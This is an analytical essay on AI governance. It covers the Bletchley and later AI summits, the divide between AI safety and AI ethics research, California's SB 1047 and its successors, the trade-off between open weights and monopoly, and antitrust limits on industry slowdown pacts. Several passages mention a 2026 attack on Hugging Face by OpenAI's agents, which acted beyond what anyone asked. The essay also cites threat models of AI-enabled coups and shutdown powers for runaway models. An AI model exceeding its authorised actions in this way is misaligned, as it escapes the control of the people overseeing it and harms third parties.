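The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names these groups:

| Guests | Number |
|---|---|
| Governments other than Britain's | 27 |
| International bodies, such as the United Nations | 7 |
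| Companies and related organisations | 40 |
| Academic and civil-society organisations | 46 |
| Trade unions | 0 |

Half of the 40 companies and related organisations at the AI Safety Summit had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Only three of the governments were African. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, one of the planners, had explained that the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting.

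Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Britain's Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, coordinated the letter. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that it marginalised the workers and communities that AI affects most.

The critics were right about the unions, but the harm-focused view did have advocates at the summit. The attendee list includes the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League as well as the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. The summit included experts from both sides but almost no representatives chosen by the people affected.

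The closing document, the Bletchley Declaration, was broader than the agenda. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records a minister telling the House of Commons that it covered human rights, fairness, accountability and the reduction of bias. But agreeing to these general aims required little of governments. Britain's main practical step was to set up a new institute to test AI models, mainly the most advanced ones.

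### From Paris to the White House

Later summits admitted more people and covered different topics. France and India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, which more than 1,000 people attended. About 60 countries signed a closing statement on jobs, energy use, market concentration and wider access to AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, while the British government thought the statement did too little about national security. Governments, foundations and companies also put $400 million into a new body, Current AI, to develop AI in the public interest.

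India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Only one of the summit's seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, while the others covered topics such as skills, inclusion, science and access to computing power. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China, but its commitments were voluntary.

Extinction therefore got less attention at the summits that included more participants. One explanation is that most governments care more about access and development. Another is that both hosts were also trying to attract investment in data centres, and discussing human extinction would not have helped them do so.

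The shift didn't simply make the harm-focused agenda dominant either. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither predictions of utopia or doom nor the usual list of immediate harms describes the dangers for poorer countries well. It points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate chatbots, and criticises rich countries for treating existential risk as the most important one.

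The last and smallest group to meet was President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, who signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. The accord, which has no legal force, deals with the companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No other government signed it, nor did any union or consumer group, though these companies' systems reach people all over the world.

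### A claim to take part even when the experts are right

The procedural objection to such meetings is that people exposed to a risk, or burdened by a remedy for it, have a claim to take part in deciding what to do. They keep this claim even if the experts choose correctly without them. Similarly, a doctor who operates without asking wrongs the patient, even if the operation was the best treatment.

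This is different from the argument that a more varied group makes better decisions. That argument is about accuracy, and it fails wherever a narrow group is just as accurate.

In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, argue that technical fixes alone can't make AI safe, since much of the harm depends on the institutions that use it. They also argue that no group of experts should decide alone which risks count and whose values an AI system should follow.

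In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that much research in their own field, existential risk, had defined its subject by values that few people share, including longtermism and faith in technological progress. They thought that researchers could study extinction without those values, and that a small, unrepresentative group shouldn't decide how much danger the rest of humanity must accept.

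If timelines are short, part of Cremer and Kemp's criticism no longer applies, because nobody needs unusual values to object to dying within a few years. But people who share the fear of extinction can still disagree about how much risk to run and who should bear the burden of reducing it, so the rest of the criticism still applies.

Suppose the fund in the example has five trustees, who accept all the figures and choose Programme B. The users whom Programme A would have protected can still ask why those five people made the choice. But this procedural objection doesn't imply that the fund should have chosen A. If all 8 billion people voted, B might win easily, since 7.9 billion of them gain nothing from A. Even if everyone knew which 1,000 users would die without A, those users could lose the vote.

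That is a reason to follow DAIR and give the most affected people more say than others. This rule is hard to apply to extinction because everyone would die, so no group is most affected. The burdens of preventing extinction are less equal. A long pause in development could deprive a seriously ill patient of a treatment, and a rule requiring companies to monitor chatbots would matter most to people with something private to discuss.

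### Urgency, expertise and elections

Defenders of the 2023 appeals can reply that a danger only years away leaves no time to consult the world. In an emergency, people may reasonably act first and explain afterwards. But urgency excuses a warning or a short pause better than it excuses leaving the same few people in charge for years. Consultation can also be quick. Britain took about five months to arrange the Bletchley summit, enough time to convene a citizens' panel. If a mistake could be fatal and permanent, the people it would harm have an even stronger claim to be heard beforehand.

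A second reply appeals to expertise. Most people have never studied how an AI system might escape control, and they can't rank dangers they haven't heard of. Experts are needed to identify risks and estimate their odds, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk is acceptable. Their estimates of the odds also stayed far apart in the 2023 forecasting study, so a government that defers to experts must first choose which ones to follow.

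The British government could also say that voters already have representatives. According to a statement published by UK Parliament, the 28 governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration represent most of the world's population. That is true only if China is counted, and its citizens don't choose their government in competitive elections. The other signatories, including the whole European Union, have roughly 3.6 billion people, less than half the world's population, and hardly anyone in the democracies among them had voted on AI.

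Still, elected governments have a far better claim to decide than companies or charities. Voters can remove a minister who ignores them, and a minister can weigh AI against hospitals and schools. The claim is weakest when decisions affect foreigners, who have no vote. The White House accord has this problem, because Trump answers to American voters and the six company heads answer to shareholders or boards.

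The same standard applies to harm-focused critics. Nobody elected DAIR, and it chose which groups to list as most affected. It asked for those groups to have a say rather than for power of its own, but choosing who counts as affected also helps set the agenda. A trade union meets the standard better because its members can replace its leaders. Bletchley's organisers invited several research institutes that study harm to workers, but no organisation that workers control.

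### What the public asks for

Surveys give the public some say, although whoever writes the questions influences the result. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proven safe.

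British respondents also wanted stronger controls on the AI they already use. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people for *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025). Of these, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88% thought it important that government or regulators be able to stop the use of a product that risked serious harm.

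All three organisations that published these surveys work on AI policy. Even so, the answers suggest that many people want protection from both kinds of danger, but they don't show which kind people would put first if money were short.

Deliberation gives people time to learn before they answer. During the Bletchley summit, Connected by Data brought together eleven members of the public, who attended events about AI and questioned experts. This People's Panel on AI asked for a global body that would include citizens and affected groups alongside governments and companies, and for help for workers whose jobs AI changes. Eleven people can't represent a country, but their requests were mostly about who should govern AI and how, a question that the dispute over whether bias or extinction matters more tends to obscure.

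### How separate the two research communities are

If AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together, an organiser who draws on one group's network may never hear the other's concerns. Roytburg and Miller measured this separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped who had co-written papers with whom.

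Of the papers, 44.6% used only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, but 51% of these authors had work that matched keywords from both fields. The 51% probably overstates how many people truly work in both, since it would include a safety researcher who once wrote about fairness. Still, it suggests that the border between the fields is less clear than the 83.1% implies.

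Roytburg and Miller also looked at the chains of co-authors that connect the two communities. They compared the real network with one in which they had shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random:

| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
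| Safety–ethics pairs that five steps or fewer can connect | 16.9% | 21.5% |

They conclude that communication between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. The first two rows support this only weakly, because most of the chains pass through a few well-connected authors even when the labels are random. The last row is better evidence of a divide, because a researcher is about a fifth less likely to be within five steps of someone in the other community than expected from the shape of the network.

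The study covers joint authorship at conferences, so it misses journals and preprints, and researchers who read each other's work without writing together. Roytburg and Miller believe the separation has affected policy, and complain that the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 largely neglected bias and fairness. That is an exaggeration, since the report has a section on bias.

The AI ethics and AI safety communities may be moving closer in the subjects they study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. (Kasirzadeh signed the extinction statement in 2023.) Almost only the ethics papers discussed algorithmic management at work or people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, while almost only the safety papers discussed self-improving systems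 or outsiders tampering with an AI agent's reward signals. Concerns about opaque models, unreliable tests and weak governance appeared in both.

The wording of safety and ethics papers grew more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that writers' use of AI tools may have contributed by making scientific prose more uniform. They recommend joint work on shared problems and are less enthusiastic about what they call compartmentalised coexistence, in which the two sides attend the same event but keep to separate sessions. The round tables at Bletchley divided the subject in much the same way.

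### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disputes this demand, which depends on the factual claim that attention to extinction risk reduces attention to present harms. Attention is limited, but the attention given to extinction risk could be drawn from unrelated subjects instead, or concern about one danger of AI could make people more alert to the others.

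Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, two in the United States and one in both the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

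Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

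People giving these ratings can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a parliament with limited time has to choose which dangers to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the experiments as evidence that concern about one danger doesn't distract individuals from another, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

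Google searches are a rough measure of public attention. In a simple statistical model of searches from January 2022 into late 2023, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright and a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model can't rule out other causes, such as a news story about AI that prompts several kinds of search at once.

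There is no sign in the grants that work on AI's present harms lost funding either. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. The Center for AI Safety still received far more from Open Philanthropy in six months than either Ford grant was worth. This is an imbalance, but money was diverted only if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded work on present harms.

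The Bletchley summit is the best evidence for the distraction claim, because ministers' time was fixed and three of the four round tables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers. Even so, without the alarm about extinction, Britain might have held a summit on discrimination, but it might well have held none.

The claim fits regulation less well. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 followed months of publicity about extinction, but it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as setting rules for the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislators' attention, yet she called the order "quite comprehensive". Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, including the provisions on present harms and those on advanced models.

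## California's SB 1047 and the worry about monopoly

After Trump revoked the federal order, the binding American rules on advanced AI came mainly from the states. California had nearly enacted a strict law in 2024, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Many opponents feared that it would leave a few large companies in control of powerful AI. People who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about whether reducing it would justify giving a few companies that control.

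### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds, while the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

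The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
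- other harms of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could already find elsewhere did not count.

The bill required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and publish a safety plan explaining how the developer would test for critical harm. Before releasing the model, the developer had to run those tests and record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

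SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face would probably have required such a report, since OpenAI's agents did something nobody had asked them to do. The attack would have counted as a critical harm only if the damage had been enormous.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. Members of the public gained no new right to sue, though they could still rely on existing law, and employees could ask a court to protect them from retaliation. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. A court could also award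 damages.

### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but found some parts "concerning or ambiguous" (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill*, 2024).

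Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up had raised $230 million, also opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) reported her view that it was well-intentioned but would harm American innovation. She expected universities, small companies and open-source developers to suffer more than big tech companies.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected instead to using size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that large systems would have to meet strict standards even for basic tasks, while small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous could escape the rules. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", and wanted the law to consider whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

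Newsom's message doesn't mention monopoly, and his argument conflicts with the worry about it. If California had regulated small models too, more small companies would have had to pay for compliance.

### How a safety rule could concentrate power

The anti-monopoly objection begins with fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that writing a safety plan, running the tests and paying an auditor costs $5 million a year, whatever the developer's size. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million would spend 10%. Some small companies would give up or sell themselves to a larger one.

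SB 1047 could also have raised these costs over time. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared the developer's precautions with those of other companies that had built equally powerful models. If the richest companies employed hundreds of safety specialists, a court might have judged a newcomer with ten to be careless.

A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes its parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. The developer then can't block someone who tries to build a weapon with the model, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. SB 1047 nevertheless required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a model from enabling critical harm, and their tests had to consider what might happen if other people removed its safeguards. A cautious company might therefore decide not to publish its weights. Start-ups and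 universities that had built on free models would then have to rent access from the companies they hoped to compete with.

The fewer suppliers there are, the more power each has. A supplier could charge more, refuse service to a rival or a critic, and press politicians for favours. A fault in its model would also affect more people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a worse possibility, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize a country. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but AI systems might do their work instead. Such a coup would itself be a catastrophe because it would disempower millions of people, so someone with the catastrophe-focused view has reason to take the objection seriously.

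Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Economists use the term regulatory capture for cases where a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that a new agency license the most capable models, and critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep competitors out. Licensing is especially open to this abuse because nobody may operate without a licence, and established companies can lobby for conditions that newcomers can't meet.

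SB 1047 would not have required a licence. It would have created a nine-member board to approve changes to the computing thresholds, with one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community. No member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which suggests that they did not expect it to protect them from competition. But this is weak evidence, because a company that would rather have no rule may oppose even one that would hurt its competitors more.

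Capture can also prevent regulation. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a similar law in 2026, he said federal politicians had failed to act because many were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no rules, the Daily Herald reported.

### What the thresholds answer

Wiener's main reply was that the $100 million and $10 million thresholds would exempt most start-ups. The company with $50 million in revenue would probably pay nothing, because it couldn't afford to train a covered model. For a developer that had just spent $100 million on training, a compliance cost of $5 million would add 5%. The cost of training is a much larger barrier to competition, and vetoing the bill didn't lower it. SB 1047 included a plan to do so through CalCompute, a public computing service for researchers and start-ups, though the legislature would still have had to fund it.

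The thresholds don't fully answer the objection about open weights. A start-up that builds on a model from Meta would be exempt, but it would still lose its supplier if Meta stopped publishing its weights because of the law. However, the duty to shut a model down applied only to copies under the developer's control, so a company would not have had to recall weights that others had already downloaded, which would have been impossible.

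Defenders of the bill argue for caution because published weights can't be recalled. A company can change a hosted model the same day people discover that it helps them make a pathogen, but it can't change copies that thousands of people have already downloaded, and anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. Discouraging publication therefore does good if a model is dangerous and harm if it is safe. Developers must decide whether to publish before anyone knows for certain whether the model is dangerous.

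### Many defenders or few holders

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known case against controlling AI by restricting who has it. In their essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that the danger of a model's output depends on how people use it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or fraud. An email provider can check the sender and the links, so it is often better placed to stop the fraud.

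In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare two strategies. Nonproliferation limits the number of people who can obtain powerful models. Resilience makes society better at withstanding misuse and recovering from it, for example by fixing weak software. They prefer resilience because they think nonproliferation will be hard to enforce as powerful models become cheaper to build, and will leave everyone dependent on a few suppliers.

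Kapoor also co-authored *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a meeting of more than 45 specialists. It draws on the history of cybersecurity, where experts have argued for decades about publishing tools that both attackers and defenders can use. According to the US government's cybersecurity agency, specialists generally think publication helps defenders more than attackers, partly because many attackers would get the tools anyway. Open models also let independent researchers look for faults, and businesses that use them don't have to worry that a supplier will change the model without warning.

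François and colleagues acknowledge that hosted models usually come with some safeguards, while people who use open models often have to assemble their own. They also find that defences for AI agents are still limited. François's co-authors include employees of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, companies whose business has relied on open models, though others work for universities and Google DeepMind.

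The comparison with cybersecurity is weaker for other dangers. A software company can sometimes fix a fault within days and send the fix to millions of computers, but nobody can do that for human bodies when a new virus appears. In a 2019 paper, Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home. Any large city would contain a few people willing to use one, and the good intentions of everyone else would not protect the city. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) accepts that openness has large benefits but argues that some future models may be too dangerous to publish.

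Restricting powerful models to a few companies also works only if those companies can control them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which would almost certainly be one of those companies. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the access for free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. When only a few companies have the best models, outside investigators may need help from the companies they are investigating.

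Waiting has a clear advantage because a company can still publish its weights later, but can't take them back once they're public. Supporters of openness can answer that monopoly may also be hard to reverse, particularly if a company uses its position to influence the politicians who could break it up.

### Two legislators who agree on the odds

Much of this dispute is factual. Better evidence could show whether open models help defenders more than attackers, or how many small companies a safety law drives out of the market. To isolate the disagreement about values, suppose that Programme B in the fund example works by allowing only three companies to hold the most powerful models.

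Two legislators accept that the programme still saves 80,000 lives in expectation. They also agree that the restriction raises by one percentage point the chance that one of the companies gains lasting control over their country's politics. The first thinks such control would be as bad as a million deaths, so she counts the added risk as equivalent to 10,000 deaths and supports the programme. The second thinks it would be as bad as ten million deaths, which makes the expected harm equivalent to 100,000 deaths, so he opposes it. They would agree about the programme only if both thought such control was less bad than eight million deaths, or both thought it was worse, and testing AI models could not settle that question.

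They might also disagree about whether power is bad when nobody abuses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to another's unchecked will. On his view, a servant with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. If the second legislator agrees with Pettit, they will think the restriction is harmful even if no company ever takes control, because everybody already depends on the goodwill of three companies. The first legislator may think that this dependence is harmless until somebody takes advantage of it.

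But Pettit's idea doesn't clearly favour open weights. If a published model let anyone start an epidemic, everyone would depend on the goodwill of strangers. Someone who objects to unchecked power has to compare the power of a few companies, which a government can at least watch, with the power of many individuals, whom it can't.

A government could also allow only a few AI suppliers and regulate them as it regulates electricity companies, with rules on prices and a duty to serve every customer. That would shift power from the companies to the government. Someone who fears a coup may find this worse, since the country's rulers would then be among the people best placed to misuse a monopoly on AI.

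### The state laws since the veto

In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and protects employees who report dangers, as Nolan (2025) describes in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 53 omits SB 1047's compulsory audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, so it gives developers much less reason to keep their weights private. But it still uses computing power to determine which models it covers, so Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies to it too.

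Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 tells the state to set standards for "independent verification organisations" and designate those with enough expertise to assess AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register from 2029, and forbids audits by people with a conflict of interest.

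Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. From 2028, developers of the most advanced models must pay for an independent audit each year if their revenue exceeded $500 million the previous year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate Illinois, California and New York, which has a similar law, make up about 40% of the American AI market.

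| Law | What it requires of developers | Which worry it answers | Which worry remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Large developers disclose safety measures and report incidents | Liability that deters open weights | Nobody independent has to check the disclosures |
| SB 813 (California) | Nothing | Compliance costs for small companies | Developers can avoid assessment |
| AB 1405 (California) | Nothing (auditors must register) | Auditors with a stake in the result | Registration may reduce the number of auditors |
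| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yearly audit above $500 million in revenue | Compliance costs for small companies | A rich start-up with low revenue escapes the audit |

The Illinois threshold makes the fixed-cost objection hard to sustain. The $400,000 of computing access in METR's investigation would be at most 0.08% of the revenue of any company that needs an audit, although a full audit would also require staff. But because the threshold depends on revenue, a new company could raise billions from investors, train an extremely powerful model, and face no compulsory audit until its sales were high enough.

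SB 813 may also favour large companies, although it is voluntary. If somebody sues a developer for harm, the court can treat an audit as relevant evidence, and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* advises companies that an audit may help them. Companies that can't afford one would lack that advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI supported SB 813 and AB 1405, according to KultureGeek's *Californie*. Their support makes regulatory capture a more natural worry here than it was with SB 1047, though it doesn't show that the laws serve them at the public's expense.

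Regulatory capture is more likely to come through the auditors' income than through the text of either law. SB 813 lets a developer pay the organisation that assesses it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

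### The return of the shutdown power

After the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, Governor Newsom revived some of what he had vetoed. In his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he asked for advice on a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and on placing independent auditors inside AI companies. The recommendations appeared in November 2026, but they have no legal force unless the legislature, which was due to return on 7 December, acts on them.

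The recommendations would make independent testing compulsory and require auditors to hold a licence, which the state could withdraw. The state might also choose each company's auditor, so that auditors would no longer have to please the companies they audit. CalMatters adds that a surcharge on auditors' fees would pay for CalCompute, so the largest developers would help fund computing power for their potential competitors.

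State officials could also order a company to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The company could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These limits matter to people worried about concentrated power, because without them a governor could use a safety law to threaten a company that had offended him.

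A shutdown law that required developers to be able to stop every copy of a model would also make it illegal to publish weights. SB 1047 avoided this by applying the requirement only to copies the developer controlled, but a model that had spread to thousands of other computers would keep running after the state ordered a halt.

One proposal is for the state to cap the computing power that a developer spends on having AI systems design their successors, which would restrict the largest companies most. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin argues that the companies could not escape such rules by leaving, because they can't move all their researchers out of California within months. A cap might help smaller competitors catch up, so strict safety rules don't always favour the companies that are ahead.

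The panel that advised on the recommendations included Alondra Nelson, who had argued in 2023 that no group of experts should decide alone which risks count. Its report covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, lost jobs and harm to children's mental health. Its co-authors told CalMatters that testing models for those harms will also be easier once licensed auditors exist.

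## Agreements between AI companies to slow down, and competition law

AI companies could agree among themselves to slow down without waiting for a law. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such coordination. Six days later, paying customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), accusing them of making an illegal deal. The customers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies govern its safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei also fears a catastrophe, but he and Rowley disagree about who should be allowed to slow the industry down.

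### The 2026 proposals and the replies

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, AI workers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. More than 1,200 people signed, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI replied that the world might one day need to pace AI's progress, and offered to work on this with the government and other developers (reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

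Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He proposed that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He wrote that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging", and a footnote, quoted in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, mentioned "waivers of antitrust restrictions".

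Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Meta's employees had signed the July statement, but the customers did not sue Meta.

Altman soon added that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks and needed no waiver. The talks seemed to concern safety cooperation rather than slowing down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. That may explain why OpenAI was less worried than Amodei, since a shared safety test is much easier to defend in court than an agreement to slow development.

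President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from new rivals. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him and adds that the Justice Department's acting antitrust head offered to meet any leading developer with a concern.

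### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, without considering the reasons for them, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output.

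A safety motive might not protect an agreement even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI, whose worst risks fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company that relied on such leniency would risk years of litigation and damages of three times its customers' losses.

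Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explicitly forbids agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. However, an agreement is exempt if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

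European officials have accepted a public benefit under these conditions before. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. The Commission counted both the reduction in pollution and the buyers' lower electricity bills as benefits.

### Three companies and a limit on computing power

Suppose three companies have 80% of the market for paid chatbots and agree that, for a year, none of them will train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. Each had planned a larger training run costing $5 billion. Together they have 50 million subscribers, and the better models would have been worth an extra $3 a month to each subscriber. Suppose also that the agreement lowers the chance that everyone dies by 1 in 100,000, as Programme B does in the fund example.

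The companies save $15 billion that year and keep selling their existing models. The subscribers lose $36 each, or $1.8 billion in total. Chip makers lose orders, and patients may wait longer for treatments that better AI would have found (the harm Bostrom's calculation emphasises). A fourth company outside the pact gains a year to catch up with or overtake the others. If that company is careless, the pact could make everyone less safe.

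An American court would first ask whether the companies had agreed to anything, because rivals may lawfully make the same decision independently. A signed limit would prove an agreement, but the actual lawsuit has weaker evidence and relies heavily on Amodei's essay, the other leaders' public replies and the July statement. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the judge refused in November to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, but that ruling doesn't establish that an agreement existed.

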